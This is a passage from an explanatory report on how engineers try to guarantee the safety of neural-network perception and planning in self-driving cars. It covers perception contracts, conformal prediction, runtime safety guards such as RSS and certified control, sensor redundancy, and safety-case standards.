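The variants also look almost identical to the original. Giving her a lighter coat, or moving her half a metre to the left, changes many pixels by far more than two steps, so each new picture needs its own proof. With a million labelled photographs, engineers could check a million small sets of near-identical images, but nearly all the images the car will encounter fall outside those sets.

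Engineers would like to prove that the network detects a pedestrian in every image that contains one. A tool would need a mathematical description of that set of images, but nobody can write this specification for a learned component. Without it there is no precise statement to prove, so faster computers don't help. The aircraft system avoids this problem because its five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can use them to define which advice would be wrong.

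A generative network partly solves this problem. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a network takes a distance and four numbers representing the surroundings, and generates an image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the pair as one network with five inputs and checks whether the estimate is always close to the input distance. The winner proved 8 of 21 such properties and found violations of 12. But a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, which may not include, for example, an overturned lorry.

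### Perception contracts

*Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, by Hsieh, Li and colleagues, points out that staying in a lane is easy to define even though the lane itself is hard to define in terms of pixels. The paper comes from the group around Sayan Mitra at the University of Illinois that developed perception contracts. This approach states the requirement in metres and degrees and treats the network as an imprecise measuring instrument.

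Let $x$ be the car's true state, such as its position and heading, and $e$ the conditions, such as light and weather. The network's estimate is $h(x, e)$. A contract $M(x)$ is the set of estimates that are acceptable in state $x$. It has to meet two conditions for a set $R$ of safe states:

1. Conformance: $h(x, e)$ is in $M(x)$ for every state in $R$ and all the conditions covered.
2. Correctness: if the car is in $R$ and the controller acts on any estimate in $M(x)$, the car is still in $R$ at the next step.

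If both hold, a car that starts in $R$ never leaves it. For example, suppose a car is $x$ metres from the centre of its lane, and at each step steers back by half the distance it measures. With a measurement error of $e$ metres, its next position is

$$x' = x - \tfrac{1}{2}(x + e) = \tfrac{1}{2}x - \tfrac{1}{2}e.$$

If the network's error never exceeds 0.3 metres, the car's new distance from the centre is at most half the old one plus 0.15. A car that starts 0.9 metres off is within 0.6 metres after one step, 0.45 after two and 0.375 after three, and the bound approaches 0.3. This proof is complete without any description of pixels. But if the network once mistakes a tar seam for a lane marking and its estimate is off by 3 metres, a car in the centre of the lane moves 1.5 metres sideways.

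The proof therefore covers the controller, but someone has to check the network's conformance by sampling. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* reports that Mitra's team "managed to prove the safety of lane-tracking capabilities for cars", but the claim in the team's own paper is more cautious.

Hsieh and colleagues simulated a small electric vehicle that used LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings. They divided the vehicle's possible positions and headings into cells and calculated the largest error the controller could tolerate in each cell. They used a program-analysis tool to confirm that the controller's code was safe for all errors up to that size. They collected at least 300 simulated images per cell, on three types of road in daylight and at dawn, and measured how often LaneNet's estimates were within the limit. The share was above 90% in some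 cells but almost zero in cells near the centre of the lane. This is because the proof requires that the car never drift further from the centre, so a car already at the centre has no room for error. The low share there matters little in practice, since a car in the middle of its lane is in no danger.

A sample of 300 images supports only a weak bound. Even if every image conforms, the paper's formula gives 90% confidence only that at least 93.8% of estimates do. A sharper formula, for the case where every image conforms, raises this to 99.2%, which still allows one bad estimate in 130. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against treating such a figure as the probability that the system is safe, because nobody knows how the sampled conditions relate to real roads.

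Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, tried to avoid sampling by using formal verification to calculate the network's largest possible error, then calculating every state the system could reach with errors up to that size. They tested the two steps separately and left combining them to future work. For a small network that judges whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, they bounded how far the output could move if each pixel changed by up to 0.01. For an electric motor whose speed and current had to stay within 0.5 of zero, they proved one controller safe when the estimates were off by at most 0.05, but not when they could be off by 0.1. Their method also assumes that the network is exactly right whenever its input is clean, so it doesn't account for a network that misses a pedestrian in a clean image.

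### When the contract doesn't hold

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) later applied contracts to a fuller driving task, in which a simulated car follows another and keeps to its lane using LaneNet and a YOLO detector. The 54 test scenarios combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car was safe in all 54 when it had perfect information about its surroundings, but in only 9, all in clear weather, when it relied on the networks.

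They then used the contract in reverse. A second network took the first network's estimate and produced a set of true states that could have led to it, and the controller acted as if the most dangerous of these were real. If the detector reported a car 30 metres ahead but tended to overestimate distances in fog, the controller might act as if the gap were 22 metres. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe, and the car took only 2.8% longer on average to finish.

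Miao and colleagues prove that the method always works if the contract holds. The theorem is valid, but it assumes that the set contains the true state. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. In the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, the true state was outside the set. The second network, which is meant to compensate for the first network's errors, is also learned.

*VISION-SLS* (2026) plans the car's path and its controller together, and reports 100% safety in a tenth-scale racing setting where an earlier method reached 93%. Its guarantee also depends on a valid upper bound on the perception error. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2021) derives such a bound for a simpler kind of learned model, if the training data densely cover the states the vehicle can reach. Dense coverage is feasible for a few measurements such as position and heading, but hardly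 feasible for everything that might appear on a street.

Contracts suit quantities that a network can get slightly wrong, such as a distance. If the network doesn't detect a pedestrian at all, it has no estimated distance, so there is no error to bound. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, model missed detections as random interruptions and prove that a cruise controller remains stable despite them. Treating misses as random seems reasonable for a detector that loses a car for a few frames. It is less convincing if the network can't recognise a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk, because it may then miss her in every frame until impact.

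### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a sample of errors into a bound with a stated probability. It requires no knowledge of how the network works. Engineers run the network on $n$ calibration scenes for which they know the truth, and sort the errors by size. For a failure probability $\alpha$, they take the error at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The error in the next scene will be no larger than this with probability at least $1 - \alpha$.

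With 99 calibration scenes and $\alpha = 5\%$, the bound is the 95th smallest error, perhaps 0.8 metres. If the next scene is drawn in the same way as those 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95.

The scenes have to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. In practice, the mix of scenes on the road has to match the mix in the calibration data.

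There must also be enough of them. The position $k$ can't be greater than $n$, because there is no error beyond the largest. So

$$(n+1)(1-\alpha) \le n \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1.$$

For $\alpha = 10^{-7}$, that is 9,999,999 scenes. With fewer, the only valid bound is infinity.

The guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have drawn. With the minimum of ten million scenes, there is a 37% chance that the particular bound they get fails more often than $\alpha$. To be 95% sure that it doesn't, they need about 30 million scenes. The same calculation gave 30 million hours for road testing.

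A camera that records ten frames a second needs only 278 hours to produce ten million frames, but frames from one drive resemble each other far more than they resemble frames from the next day's drive, so frames from the two drives aren't exchangeable. If a car makes ten estimates a second, a failure rate of $10^{-7}$ per frame means one failure every 278 hours on average, though a single bad frame will rarely cause a crash.

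The method can't give a useful bound for a poor network. For example, if the network fails to detect pedestrians in more than a fraction $\alpha$ of scenes, and engineers count a miss as an infinite error, the bound will almost certainly be infinite however much data they collect.

It has a large advantage over road testing because engineers can run a retrained network on the same recorded scenes and get a new bound within days. The new bound is valid only if they didn't use those scenes to train or select the new version, which is hard to ensure after many updates.

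### Averages and winter evenings

The guarantee applies to scenes on average. Suppose the network misses half of all pedestrians at dusk and no others, and that dusk pedestrians appear in 0.2% of scenes. It then fails in 0.1% of scenes, so a claim of 99.9% reliability is true, even though a pedestrian at dusk has a 50% chance of being missed.

Engineers can calibrate separately for each group of scenes. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) does something similar for a tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner. It divides the car's possible states into regions, calculates an error bound for each, and uses those bounds to calculate where the car could end up. But engineers have to think of each group in advance and collect at least $1/\alpha - 1$ scenes for it.

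Now suppose that in winter, dusk pedestrians appear in 4% of scenes. The failure rate rises from 0.1% to 2%, although the network hasn't changed. In general, a shift in conditions can add as much to the failure probability as the share of scenes it affects, so a smaller shift is enough to invalidate a stricter guarantee. If one scene in 10,000 is of a kind that the calibration data lacked, a guarantee of one failure in ten million weakens to about one in 10,000.

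Perception contracts have the same weakness. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* that earlier work on contracts gave no guarantee once visual conditions changed. They propose a two-layer guarantee, which gives the probability that the system is safe if the new conditions fit the model and the probability, judged from new data, that they do fit. Reporting these separately is more honest than giving a single figure. But they have tried the method only on an artificial navigation task and a toy problem in which a car climbs a hill, and it needs data from the new conditions before it can give any guarantee about them.

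### Planners and the people around them

So far, the network only had to observe. A learned planner also changes what happens next, and this makes guarantees harder to get.

Proofs about learned controllers exist for small, closed problems. One benchmark in the 2026 competition covers control tasks with two to six state variables and tests whether a learned safety rule holds in every possible state. The winner settled all 12 questions, half of them by finding a violation of the rule. These proofs rely on a known model of how the system moves. On a road, the state includes every other road user, and nobody has an exact model of what they will do.

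Conformal prediction has a circular problem, because using its error bound can change the traffic the bound describes. Suppose engineers record how far other cars deviate from the planner's predictions, and calculate that the error is at most two metres in 99% of cases. When they give this bound to the planner, it becomes more cautious and leaves larger gaps, and other drivers start cutting into them. The recordings came from traffic around the less cautious planner, so they are no longer exchangeable with the new traffic, and the 99% guarantee no longer holds.

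Engineers could treat each complete drive as one example, which would include everyone's reactions. But they would then need new drives for every version of the planner, so the method would amount to road testing. Alternatively, they could assume limits on what other road users do, such as how hard the car ahead can brake, as safe-distance rules do.

A planner's own small mistakes also accumulate. A planner that learned by imitating human drivers can drift into situations that good drivers rarely get into, where it has little training data and makes larger mistakes. Guan and colleagues list both planning under uncertainty and assuring safety while driving among the field's open problems. An end-to-end system may not even contain an estimate of distance or lane position that engineers could attach a contract to.

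### What engineers can use now

Counterexamples may be the most practical result of formal verification. Engineers can use the 36 altered traffic signs to see where a network is fragile before anyone drives with it. Verification can also provide proofs for small networks whose inputs are physical quantities, such as the network in a cruise controller.

Contracts are useful for setting requirements. In Quanta Magazine, Luca Carlone of MIT says that perception doesn't have to be perfect, only "good enough so as not to put safety at risk". An engineer can calculate how accurate perception has to be for a given controller, as Wang and colleagues did for the motor, and reject a network that falls short. The results can also inform the ODD. Before Miao and colleagues added their correction, their simulated car was safe in clear weather but in none of the scenarios with fog and rain, so a car like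 that should not drive itself in fog.

None of this work proves that a camera network detects nearly every pedestrian on real roads. The driving experiments used simulators, tenth-scale cars or very small images, and none came near a failure rate of $10^{-7}$. Premise 2 is currently right for the trained model itself. An assessor could accept a proof of the controller's half of a perception contract, but would still have to judge the network's half from samples, and showing a very low failure rate this way takes about as many samples as it does on the road.

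## Can safety be guaranteed by safeguards around the network?

A car might be safe even without a proof that its network is safe. Engineers could check each of the learned planner's commands with a second, much simpler program that blocks or replaces the dangerous ones. If this runtime monitor is small enough to verify completely, the car would carry out only safe commands, whatever the planner outputs.

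Aircraft already use a version of this idea. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Boeing 777 runs a complex controller alongside a simpler one, based on the control laws of the older 747, which keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design. The general form of this arrangement is called the Simplex architecture. Its designers work out the recovery region, the states from which the simple controller can still bring the vehicle back to safety. The complex controller drives inside this region, and the simple one takes over at the boundary, because beyond it even perfect braking may come too late.

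A vehicle's trusted base is the set of parts that must work for the vehicle to be safe. A safeguard makes certification easier if it shrinks the trusted base, so it matters a lot whether the perception network is still part of that base.

### One control cycle

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, built a guard for TransFuser v6, an end-to-end network that drives in a simulator. The guard sits between the network and the car's controls and has no learned parts of its own. Each cycle has four steps:

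1. The network takes in camera, radar and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser beams). It proposes a steering angle and a number $u$, which runs from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle.
2. The guard reads the detected objects, overhead map and planned path that the network produced along the way, together with the radar returns.
3. Five rules turn the scene into limits. Four of them cap $u$, for obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights and pedestrians. The fifth restricts steering at higher speeds.
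4. The guard replaces the command with the nearest one that meets every limit. If the command already meets them all, it goes through unchanged.

The pedestrian rule compares the car's speed $v$ with the highest speed from which it could still stop in the available distance $d$:

$$v_{\text{stop}} = \sqrt{2ad}, \qquad u \le \frac{v_{\text{stop}} - v}{c}$$

Here $a$ is the braking rate and $c$ is a scaling constant. Suppose a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead, the car is doing 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), and the network proposes light throttle, $u = 0.3$. With made-up settings of a 5-metre buffer, $a = 4$ m/s² and $c = 3$ m/s, the safe speed is $\sqrt{2 \times 4 \times 15} = 10.95$ m/s and the limit is

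$$\frac{10.95 - 13.9}{3} = -0.98.$$

The guard therefore changes light throttle into almost full braking and leaves the steering unchanged. Engineers can later see which rule caused the change, something they usually can't do for a decision made inside the network.

The Fail2Drive benchmark pairs driving scenes with shifted versions of them. On the shifted routes, the guard raised the share of runs completed cleanly from 70.7% to 81.3%. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of runs to 3.0%, or from about 19 to 9 in 300 runs. The improvement is useful, but a car that hits a pedestrian in 3% of difficult runs is nowhere near safe. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) reports a similar result from building safety constraints into the planner itself, which cut catastrophic failures on another benchmark by 48%.

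Some failures remain because the guard can act only on the outputs of the sensors and the network, and it can't plan a better route. In one run, the network planned a path into the oncoming lane. No permitted command would have let the car continue, so the guard kept it stopped until the run's time ran out.

On a real road, the system also needs somewhere to stop. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of such fallbacks, calls the goal a minimal risk condition, such as standing still on the shoulder. To get there, the car needs a backup path that is safe all the way to the end, and brakes and steering that still work. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot has duplicate brakes and steering so the car stays controllable if a component fails. The logic that switches between main and backup systems can fail too, and the review notes that research on driving algorithms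 tends to neglect this risk.

### A provable following distance

The guard's obstacle rule comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind, into mathematics. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed RSS at the Israeli company Mobileye and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

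Suppose a car follows another in the same lane. In the worst case, the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, and the following car accelerates throughout its response time $\rho$ before it starts to brake. To avoid a collision, the following car needs a gap of at least

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $a$ is the rear car's greatest acceleration, $b_r$ is the least braking it will apply, and $b_f$ is the hardest braking it expects from the front car. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

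Let both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a = 2$ m/s², $b_r = 6$ m/s² and $b_f = 8$ m/s². Then

$$d_{\min} = 15 + 0.25 + \frac{31^2}{12} - \frac{30^2}{16} = 15 + 0.25 + 80.1 - 56.3 \approx 39 \text{ m,}$$

which is a gap of 1.3 seconds.

The proof that this works is by induction. While the gap is safe, there can't be a collision. As soon as it becomes unsafe, the rear car has to respond as the formula assumes, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula guarantees that it won't hit the front car in the meantime. The same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes unsafe, so the proof covers the whole drive. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for movement along the lane with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, and translated the model into code in a way that preserves the proof.

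The theorem is only as good as the numbers that go into it. Changing one of them at a time in the example gives these safe distances:

| What is really true | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| Everything is as assumed | 39 m |
| The front car is doing 27 m/s, not 30 | 50 m |
| The front car brakes at 10 m/s², not 8 | 50 m |
| The rear car manages only 5 m/s², not 6 | 55 m |
| The front car is standing still | 95 m |

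If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² and the gap is only 39 metres, the rear car can hit it at about 42 km/h. To be safe, engineers could assume harder braking, but the car would then leave gaps large enough to hold up traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values.

RSS guarantees that a car following its rules won't be responsible for a collision, and that there would be no collisions if all road users followed them. It doesn't guarantee that the car will avoid every accident, since a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop others from driving into it. RSS also lets the car assume that a hidden pedestrian won't emerge faster than some reasonable limit. If the woman between the two parked vans runs out faster than that, the car must still brake, but it could hit her without breaking the rules. A competent and careful driver might have passed the vans more slowly,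 so the legal benchmark could be stricter than the RSS rules.

The proof also assumes that the car has correct positions and speeds for other road users. If the network doesn't detect the car ahead, RSS can't check the gap to it. RSS can therefore remove the need to trust a learned planner, which is a real gain for end-to-end designs, but perception must still be trusted.

### Making the main system supply the evidence

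Jackson and colleagues tried to remove perception from the trusted base as well. They argue that a monitor with its own simple perception, the obvious solution, can't be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive all at once. A tolerant monitor steps in only when there is real danger, and a sensitive one prevents collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions. For example, snowflakes reflect lidar beams. A monitor that brakes only when at least 10% of the beams come back early will miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer, but one with a lower threshold will brake for snow. Software that can tell snow from motorcycles is much harder to verify.

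In certified control, the main system does this difficult work and the monitor only checks the result. To keep driving, the main system has to send the monitor a certificate containing the action it proposes and sensor readings that show the action is safe. The sensors digitally sign their readings, so the main system can select readings but can't forge them. If the certificate fails the check, the monitor blocks the action.

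For lidar the check is simple geometry. Each reading shows that nothing stood between the scanner and the point where the beam bounced back, so a dense grid of distant points across the lane shows that the lane is clear. The monitor checks that:

- every point is at least the car's stopping distance away
- the points reach from one side of the lane to the other and from bottom to top
- no gap between neighbouring points is larger than a set limit.

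Any object taller and wider than the permitted gaps would leave a visible hole, so the monitor can detect it without identifying it. If the woman in the dark coat stands in the lane within the stopping distance, she blocks the beams and the certificate fails, even if the camera network has missed her.

The researchers tried this on a tenth-scale car. They dropped paper confetti in front of it to simulate snow. The controller filtered out the confetti's reflections, and the monitor correctly let the car continue. They then altered the controller so that it wrongly discarded reflections from plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The monitor found the gap and rejected the certificate. These demonstrations did not measure a failure rate.

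The monitor has 32 lines of code. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the code performs the three checks correctly, and used Z3, an automated solver, to confirm that the checks rule out a large enough obstacle for grids of up to 100 points. The controller has 2,162 lines, all but 98 of them in general-purpose libraries. Counting the libraries is still reasonable, because a monitor that filtered out snow itself would need them too.

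The researchers acknowledge several limits. The guarantee still depends on the sensors, brakes and steering working correctly. A paper bag and a fallen rock can leave the same hole in the grid, so the car may brake hard for a bag. A tall but very thin object can slip between the points. Finding the lane is a separate problem, and they had not yet verified their certificates for it. They also treated the test car as if it were always travelling at top speed.

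They also assume that a logical argument can justify what the main controller does, and they contrast this with end-to-end learning. The lidar check could probably still work behind an end-to-end network if separate software assembled the certificate. But the check would only show that the lane is clear now. It would not cover a red light or a child on the kerb who is about to run out.

### Do two channels miss the same pedestrian?

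A more common approach is to have several sensors look for the same hazard. Suppose that a camera channel and a radar channel each miss one hazard in 10,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same hazard with probability

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-8},$$

or once in 100 million. This would also solve much of the testing problem. Showing directly that the pair fails less than once in 100 million takes about 300 million hazards without a joint miss, but showing that each channel fails less than once in 10,000 takes only 30,000 to 40,000 per channel.

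Now suppose that 1% of the misses have a common cause, such as thick spray, which affects both channels. One hazard in a million then defeats both, and the pair is a hundred times worse than the calculation promised. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the general formula for two channels with the same small miss rate $p$:

$$p_{\text{both}} \approx r p + p^2$$

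where $r$ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent channels to 1 for channels that always fail together. For $p = 10^{-4}$:

| Correlation | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hazard in 100 million |
| 0.01 | 1 in about a million |
| 0.6 | 1 in about 17,000 |

With a correlation of 0.6, the second channel prevents only 40% of the misses.

Mobileye relied on this kind of argument in 2017, when Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claimed that their design could guarantee a rate of $10^{-9}$ deaths per hour using about 100,000 hours of recorded driving data, instead of the billion hours that direct testing would need. This estimate assumes that two independent channels each fail dangerously about once in 32,000 hours, since $32{,}000^2$ is about a billion and testing each channel takes roughly three times 32,000 hours. This was a company's claim about its own design, and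 it depends heavily on the channels failing almost independently.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between the errors of paired neural networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. It was 0.71 to 0.74 when both networks had learned from the same images and 0.57 to 0.66 when they had learned from different ones. Changing the network's architecture made almost no difference. Giving the networks different views of the same object helped more, but not enough to get the full benefit of redundancy. The figures may not carry over to a car's camera and radar, because these were toy tasks and the networks misclassified between 9% and 34% of the images. The results do show that training two networks separately is not enough to make their errors independent.

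Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, found a larger benefit from varied architectures in a driving simulator. One small detector got about 19% of objects wrong, counting both misses and false detections. When they added a second detector from the same family, both were wrong on about 16%. When the second detector had a different design instead, both were wrong on 8%. With five varied detectors, all five were wrong on 4%. The 4% figure is a best case, because the system would still have to work out which detector was right.

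Ordinary software has the same problem. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs for the same task failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People who work from the same description tend to misunderstand the same parts of it.

Different types of sensor are more likely to fail independently because physical conditions affect them differently. Low sun, for example, can blind a camera without affecting radar. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that this reasoning can fail when software freezes or delays the data before the car combines it, or when bad weather coincides with a worn or misaligned sensor.

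A company could try to measure the correlation, but Gottschalk and colleagues show that this saves almost no testing. Confirming that the correlation is low enough for a joint miss rate of $10^{-8}$ would take at least 270 million examples, about as many as testing the pair directly. Redundancy almost certainly makes a car safer, but the very low failure rates it seems to offer depend on the assumption that the correlation is low, which engineers mostly have to defend with physical arguments.

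### Noticing the unfamiliar

A monitor could also check for scenes unlike those in the training data and make the car slow down or stop. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a design that compares the outputs of several learned perception models during the drive, excludes any model whose output differs strongly from the others, and can switch to a separate perception path that doesn't use AI.

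Disagreement between models and low confidence are both useful warning signs, but the worst errors may produce neither. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted their test images by how uncertain the networks were. On the most uncertain images, the correlation between the networks' errors fell to between 0.23 and 0.45. On the most confident ones, it was close to 1, so when one network was wrong the other nearly always was too. Some of these images may have been mislabeled. Still, if two networks both confidently report that an occupied street is empty, a monitor that compares them won't detect the error.

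False alarms are the other difficulty, because dangerously unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one scene in 100,000 is dangerously unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 95% of these but also raises an alarm in 1% of ordinary scenes. In 100,000 scenes, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and one correct one. If the car checks a new scene every second, it would get a false alarm about every 100 seconds. Getting only one false alarm per 100 hours of driving would require a false alarm rate of one in 360,000 scenes, and a detector tuned to that rate would miss more of the dangerous scenes.

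A false alarm can be dangerous if it makes the car brake hard on a motorway. Systems that compare several channels are prone to false alarms. *The Safety Shell* (2023), which compares monitor designs, notes that the outputs of different perception systems constantly vary in details that don't matter, and that in some designs each mismatch can trigger the fallback and stop the car.

On Fail2Drive's shifted routes, the guard around TransFuser v6 raised the share of runs in which the car drove too slowly from 72% to 92%, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. On a second benchmark, where the network already drove well, the guard reduced the success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%. An engineer can always make a monitor safer by making it more cautious, but eventually the car is no longer useful, or other drivers start hitting it from behind.

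### What BMW put on the road

BMW's Personal Pilot L3, a Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, combines several of these safeguards in a car that has regulatory approval. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Werling is at BMW, so this is partly the company's account of its own product, and the paper's numerical examples are simplified.

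A "comfort channel" does the normal driving, using combined data from all the sensors. Camera, radar and lidar channels each check independently whether the car is keeping a safe distance. If at least two of the three detect a violation, the system switches to a safe fallback trajectory. A single faulty channel can't cause or prevent an emergency stop. In heavy rain, such a system can slow down, prompt the driver to take over, or stop the car.

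One of the paper's examples shows why BMW needs the redundancy. A stopped vehicle sticks out into the lane, which happens about once in 50 hours of driving, and one collision in ten would cause a serious injury. If the company allows $10^{-9}$ such injuries per hour from this hazard, the system may fail in at most

$$\frac{10^{-9}}{0.02 \times 0.1} = 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

of these encounters, or one in two million. BMW can't stage millions of encounters to test this. But if the three channels are equally good and independent, each may fail about once in 2,450 encounters, which a company can test.

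The paper makes the same point with test data. In 1,000 test encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. If their misses are independent, the estimated chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 1 in 90,000. But if spray blinds two sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000, that alone makes these shared misses about nine times as common as estimated, and there is a 90% chance that it never happens during the test.

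In their full method, Werling and colleagues look for factors that affect several parts of the system and include them in a simulation of the overall risk, rather than simply assuming independence. Rain, for instance, shortens the distance at which the sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so late detection and long braking distances tend to occur together. A model that treated the two as unrelated could underestimate the risk.

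Because the design does not rely on the comfort channel for safety, a manufacturer could in principle use an end-to-end planner there, although the channel is not described as end-to-end. Guan and colleagues expect end-to-end systems will probably need a safety layer of this kind, since formal guarantees for them remain limited. The three checking channels would still have to detect the obstacle, whatever planner they supervise.

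BMW's traffic-jam system also has a much easier task than a robotaxi. It drives at 60 km/h on motorways, which have few pedestrians, no oncoming traffic and no traffic lights. Werling and colleagues say that restricting the product usually reduces risk more than anything else, and in one example they advise leaving out automatic lane changes because the sensors could not meet the required failure rate. For the remaining features, the risk estimate is only as reliable as the engineers' list of things that could blind two sensors at once, and an approval authority has to judge whether that list is complete.

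## Can a structured safety argument take the place of proof?

BMW's argument for its three sensor channels combines test results, calculations and engineers' judgment about what could blind two sensors at once. Writing such an argument down as a safety case lets someone else check how the evidence supports each claim.

Nuclear and aviation engineers have long used safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that these safety cases relied on precise specifications and well-understood components, so engineers could mostly reason from the design. With AI, engineers have to rely more on statistics and on comparison with a baseline such as human performance.

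### A claim about pedestrians

Suppose a company wants to show that its car detects pedestrians well enough in its ODD, which is city streets by day and at dusk. It first has to define "well enough". To use a made-up figure, it might allow the car to detect a pedestrian too late in at most one encounter in 100,000. It then divides the claim into parts that it can support separately:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption that would sink it |
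|---|---|---|
| Data: the images cover the pedestrians, streets and light in the ODD | Counts by clothing, distance, light and concealment; checks on a sample of labels | The engineers thought of every kind of pedestrian that matters |
| Training: the developers chose the safest version of the network | Training log; selection criterion and the reasons for it | A better average score doesn't hide a worse score for some group |
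| Testing: the network stays within the limit in scenes it hasn't met before | Results from separate testers, overall and by group | The test scenes resemble the road |
| Monitoring: the car notices unfamiliar conditions and slows down | Detection and false-alarm rates of the monitor | The network isn't confidently wrong |
| Field experience: the limit also holds on the road | Near misses, crashes, disagreements between sensors | The cars record the pedestrians they miss |

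Several of these assumptions can fail together. If the engineers forgot about dark coats when they listed kinds of pedestrians, dark coats will probably be rare in both the training and test images. The network then passes its test, and the monitor doesn't help if the network classifies the street as empty with high confidence. Field experience might reveal the problem, but perhaps only after a car has hit someone.

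The test results also have to be strong enough to support the claim. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000 encounters takes about 300,000 representative encounters without a failure. A company may not have that many, even if it has carefully filled in every other cell of the table.

### What the guides ask for

Companies can draw on several guides. The most relevant here are UL 4600, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS, which are all voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires them.

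UL 4600 is a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, published by the US standards organisation UL. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard prescribes the topics a safety case must address, such as risk analysis, data integrity and the validation of learned functions, but lets the company choose its technology and design process. It sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass/fail criteria for safety.

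UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023) illustrates its goal-based approach with a safety case for avoiding pedestrians, which might say that the vehicle will "maneuver around detected pedestrians" and stop if it can't. This assumes that the vehicle detects the pedestrians, which is the hardest part and needs a claim of its own. UL 4600 contains long lists of prompts to help engineers notice such gaps. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes these lists as non-exhaustive and the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

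ISO/PAS 8800, the ISO document on AI in road vehicles, sets out a life cycle that starts with an assurance argument and safety requirements for the AI, then moves on to data and model development (*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, 2026). It also describes safety-related properties of AI systems that engineers can use to support a claim of no unreasonable risk. But according to the scope published by BSI, the British standards body, it doesn't cover particular methods such as deep neural networks in detail. BSI has therefore published a worked example for a learned object detector, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025).

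Werling and colleagues find a more basic gap. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already turned the whole vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component, but they say this hasn't been done for Level 3 systems. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), which builds a safety argument about delayed steering in a car that uses a language model, also finds that the available solutions are incomplete.

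The most practical help with the learned part comes from the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a template that the engineers fill in with their own claims and evidence.

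AMLAS uses requirements on the network's outputs in place of the missing specification. In one example, the engineers start from the requirement that the system identify pedestrians near a crossing, in their correct positions, from 50 metres away. They turn this into a rule that the box the network draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that would contain the pedestrian. Anyone can check this without knowing how the network works, but only on images that someone has labelled.

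AMLAS mainly covers networks that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error. It uses a delivery vehicle as its example but leaves a demonstration on a physical robot to future work.

None of these guides specifies how often a car may miss a pedestrian. AMLAS relies on domain experts or regulators to set the acceptable risk, and regulators mostly leave the figure to the manufacturer.

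### A case with the evidence filled in

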